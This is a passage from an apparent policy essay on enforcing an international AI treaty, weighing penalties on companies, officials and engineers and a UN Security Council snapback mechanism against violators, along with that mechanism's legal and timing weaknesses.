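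The idea offers more leverage now, because governments ran the atomic plants of the 1940s, while private companies build most frontier AI. A company has foreign customers and executives who travel, and it may also depend on other companies for its hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If either broke a treaty, the American government could order those suppliers to cut it off, which would take effect far sooner than any embargo. Foreign governments could fine the firm or bar it from their markets without the Security Council's approval. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models.

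These penalties would do little against a company that was cheating on its government's behalf, because the government could pay the fines, supply the chips and tell the executives not to travel abroad.

Punishing the officials behind the project would be harder still. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He visited Mongolia the next year, and although it was obliged to arrest him as a member of the court, it did not. Such measures make travel harder for their targets, but they have not changed the policy of a great power.

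Engineers may respond more than ministers to the threat of personal penalties. Few people know how to manage the largest training runs, and many of them hope to work abroad. A possible visa ban or prosecution might lead some to refuse the work, or to report it if a treaty offered them immunity for doing so. One defector did more to expose the Soviet biological programme than years of diplomatic protest, so penalties on individuals might help more with detection than with punishment.

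*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes giving research institutions a formal right to stop dangerous uses of their work, with an appeals procedure and protection against retaliation. That could help at a university or company in a country whose courts would uphold the right. In a secret military project, an engineer who invoked it would be relying on the government that was breaking the treaty to uphold that right.

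### Snapback against a permanent member

The Iran agreement showed that the Council could set up a vote in which a veto restored sanctions instead of blocking them. Suppose it did the same for AI. On the day a treaty took effect, the Council would adopt and suspend a list of sanctions against any party that broke the limits, including the United States and China. If a party reported a serious breach, the sanctions would apply after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

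If Washington accused Beijing, China would need a resolution to keep the sanctions off, and the United States could veto it. China's own veto would not help, because blocking the resolution would bring the sanctions into force. The rule would work the same way if Beijing accused Washington. Neither country would have to give up its vote, and nobody would have to amend the Charter. But both would have to vote for the original resolution, knowing that it could be used against them.

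The legal basis would be weaker than in Iran's case. The Council had already found Iran in breach of its demands and imposed the sanctions that snapback later restored. For AI, it would have to decide in advance that a breach would threaten the peace. It did something similar in Resolution 1540 of 2004, when it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace without naming an offender.

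Timing is a worse problem. On a million chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would finish about a day before the sanctions began. The Council could shorten the delay to three days, but that would leave almost no time to find out whether the accusation was true. Tying the rule to an event that needs little investigation, such as the expulsion of inspectors, would help.

Even timely sanctions would work only if other countries applied them. Russia and China have refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran, which has a fairly small economy. An embargo on China would deprive many countries of their largest trading partner, and one on the United States would threaten their access to dollars. Some wavering governments might comply because the Council ordered it to be done, but the Council could not punish those that refused, because the accused country could veto any new penalty against its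 friends.

The accused could also call the notice invalid, as most of the Council did when the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Or it could send a notice of its own. If Beijing answered an American accusation with its own the next day, both sets of sanctions would take effect within a day of each other, and every UN member would have a legal duty to embargo the world's two largest economies, which none would do. The threat of a counter-notice would discourage true accusations as much as false ones.

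The sanctions would be hard to end, too. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the accuser could veto, so a violator that returned to compliance would have to trust its rival not to block it. An expiry date would solve that problem, but the violator could then veto any renewal and wait for the sanctions to lapse. The treaty could instead let a technical body end the sanctions by certifying that the violation had stopped. Both governments would then fight over who sat on that body and how it voted, much as Gromyko objected to the Authority's certificates in 1946.
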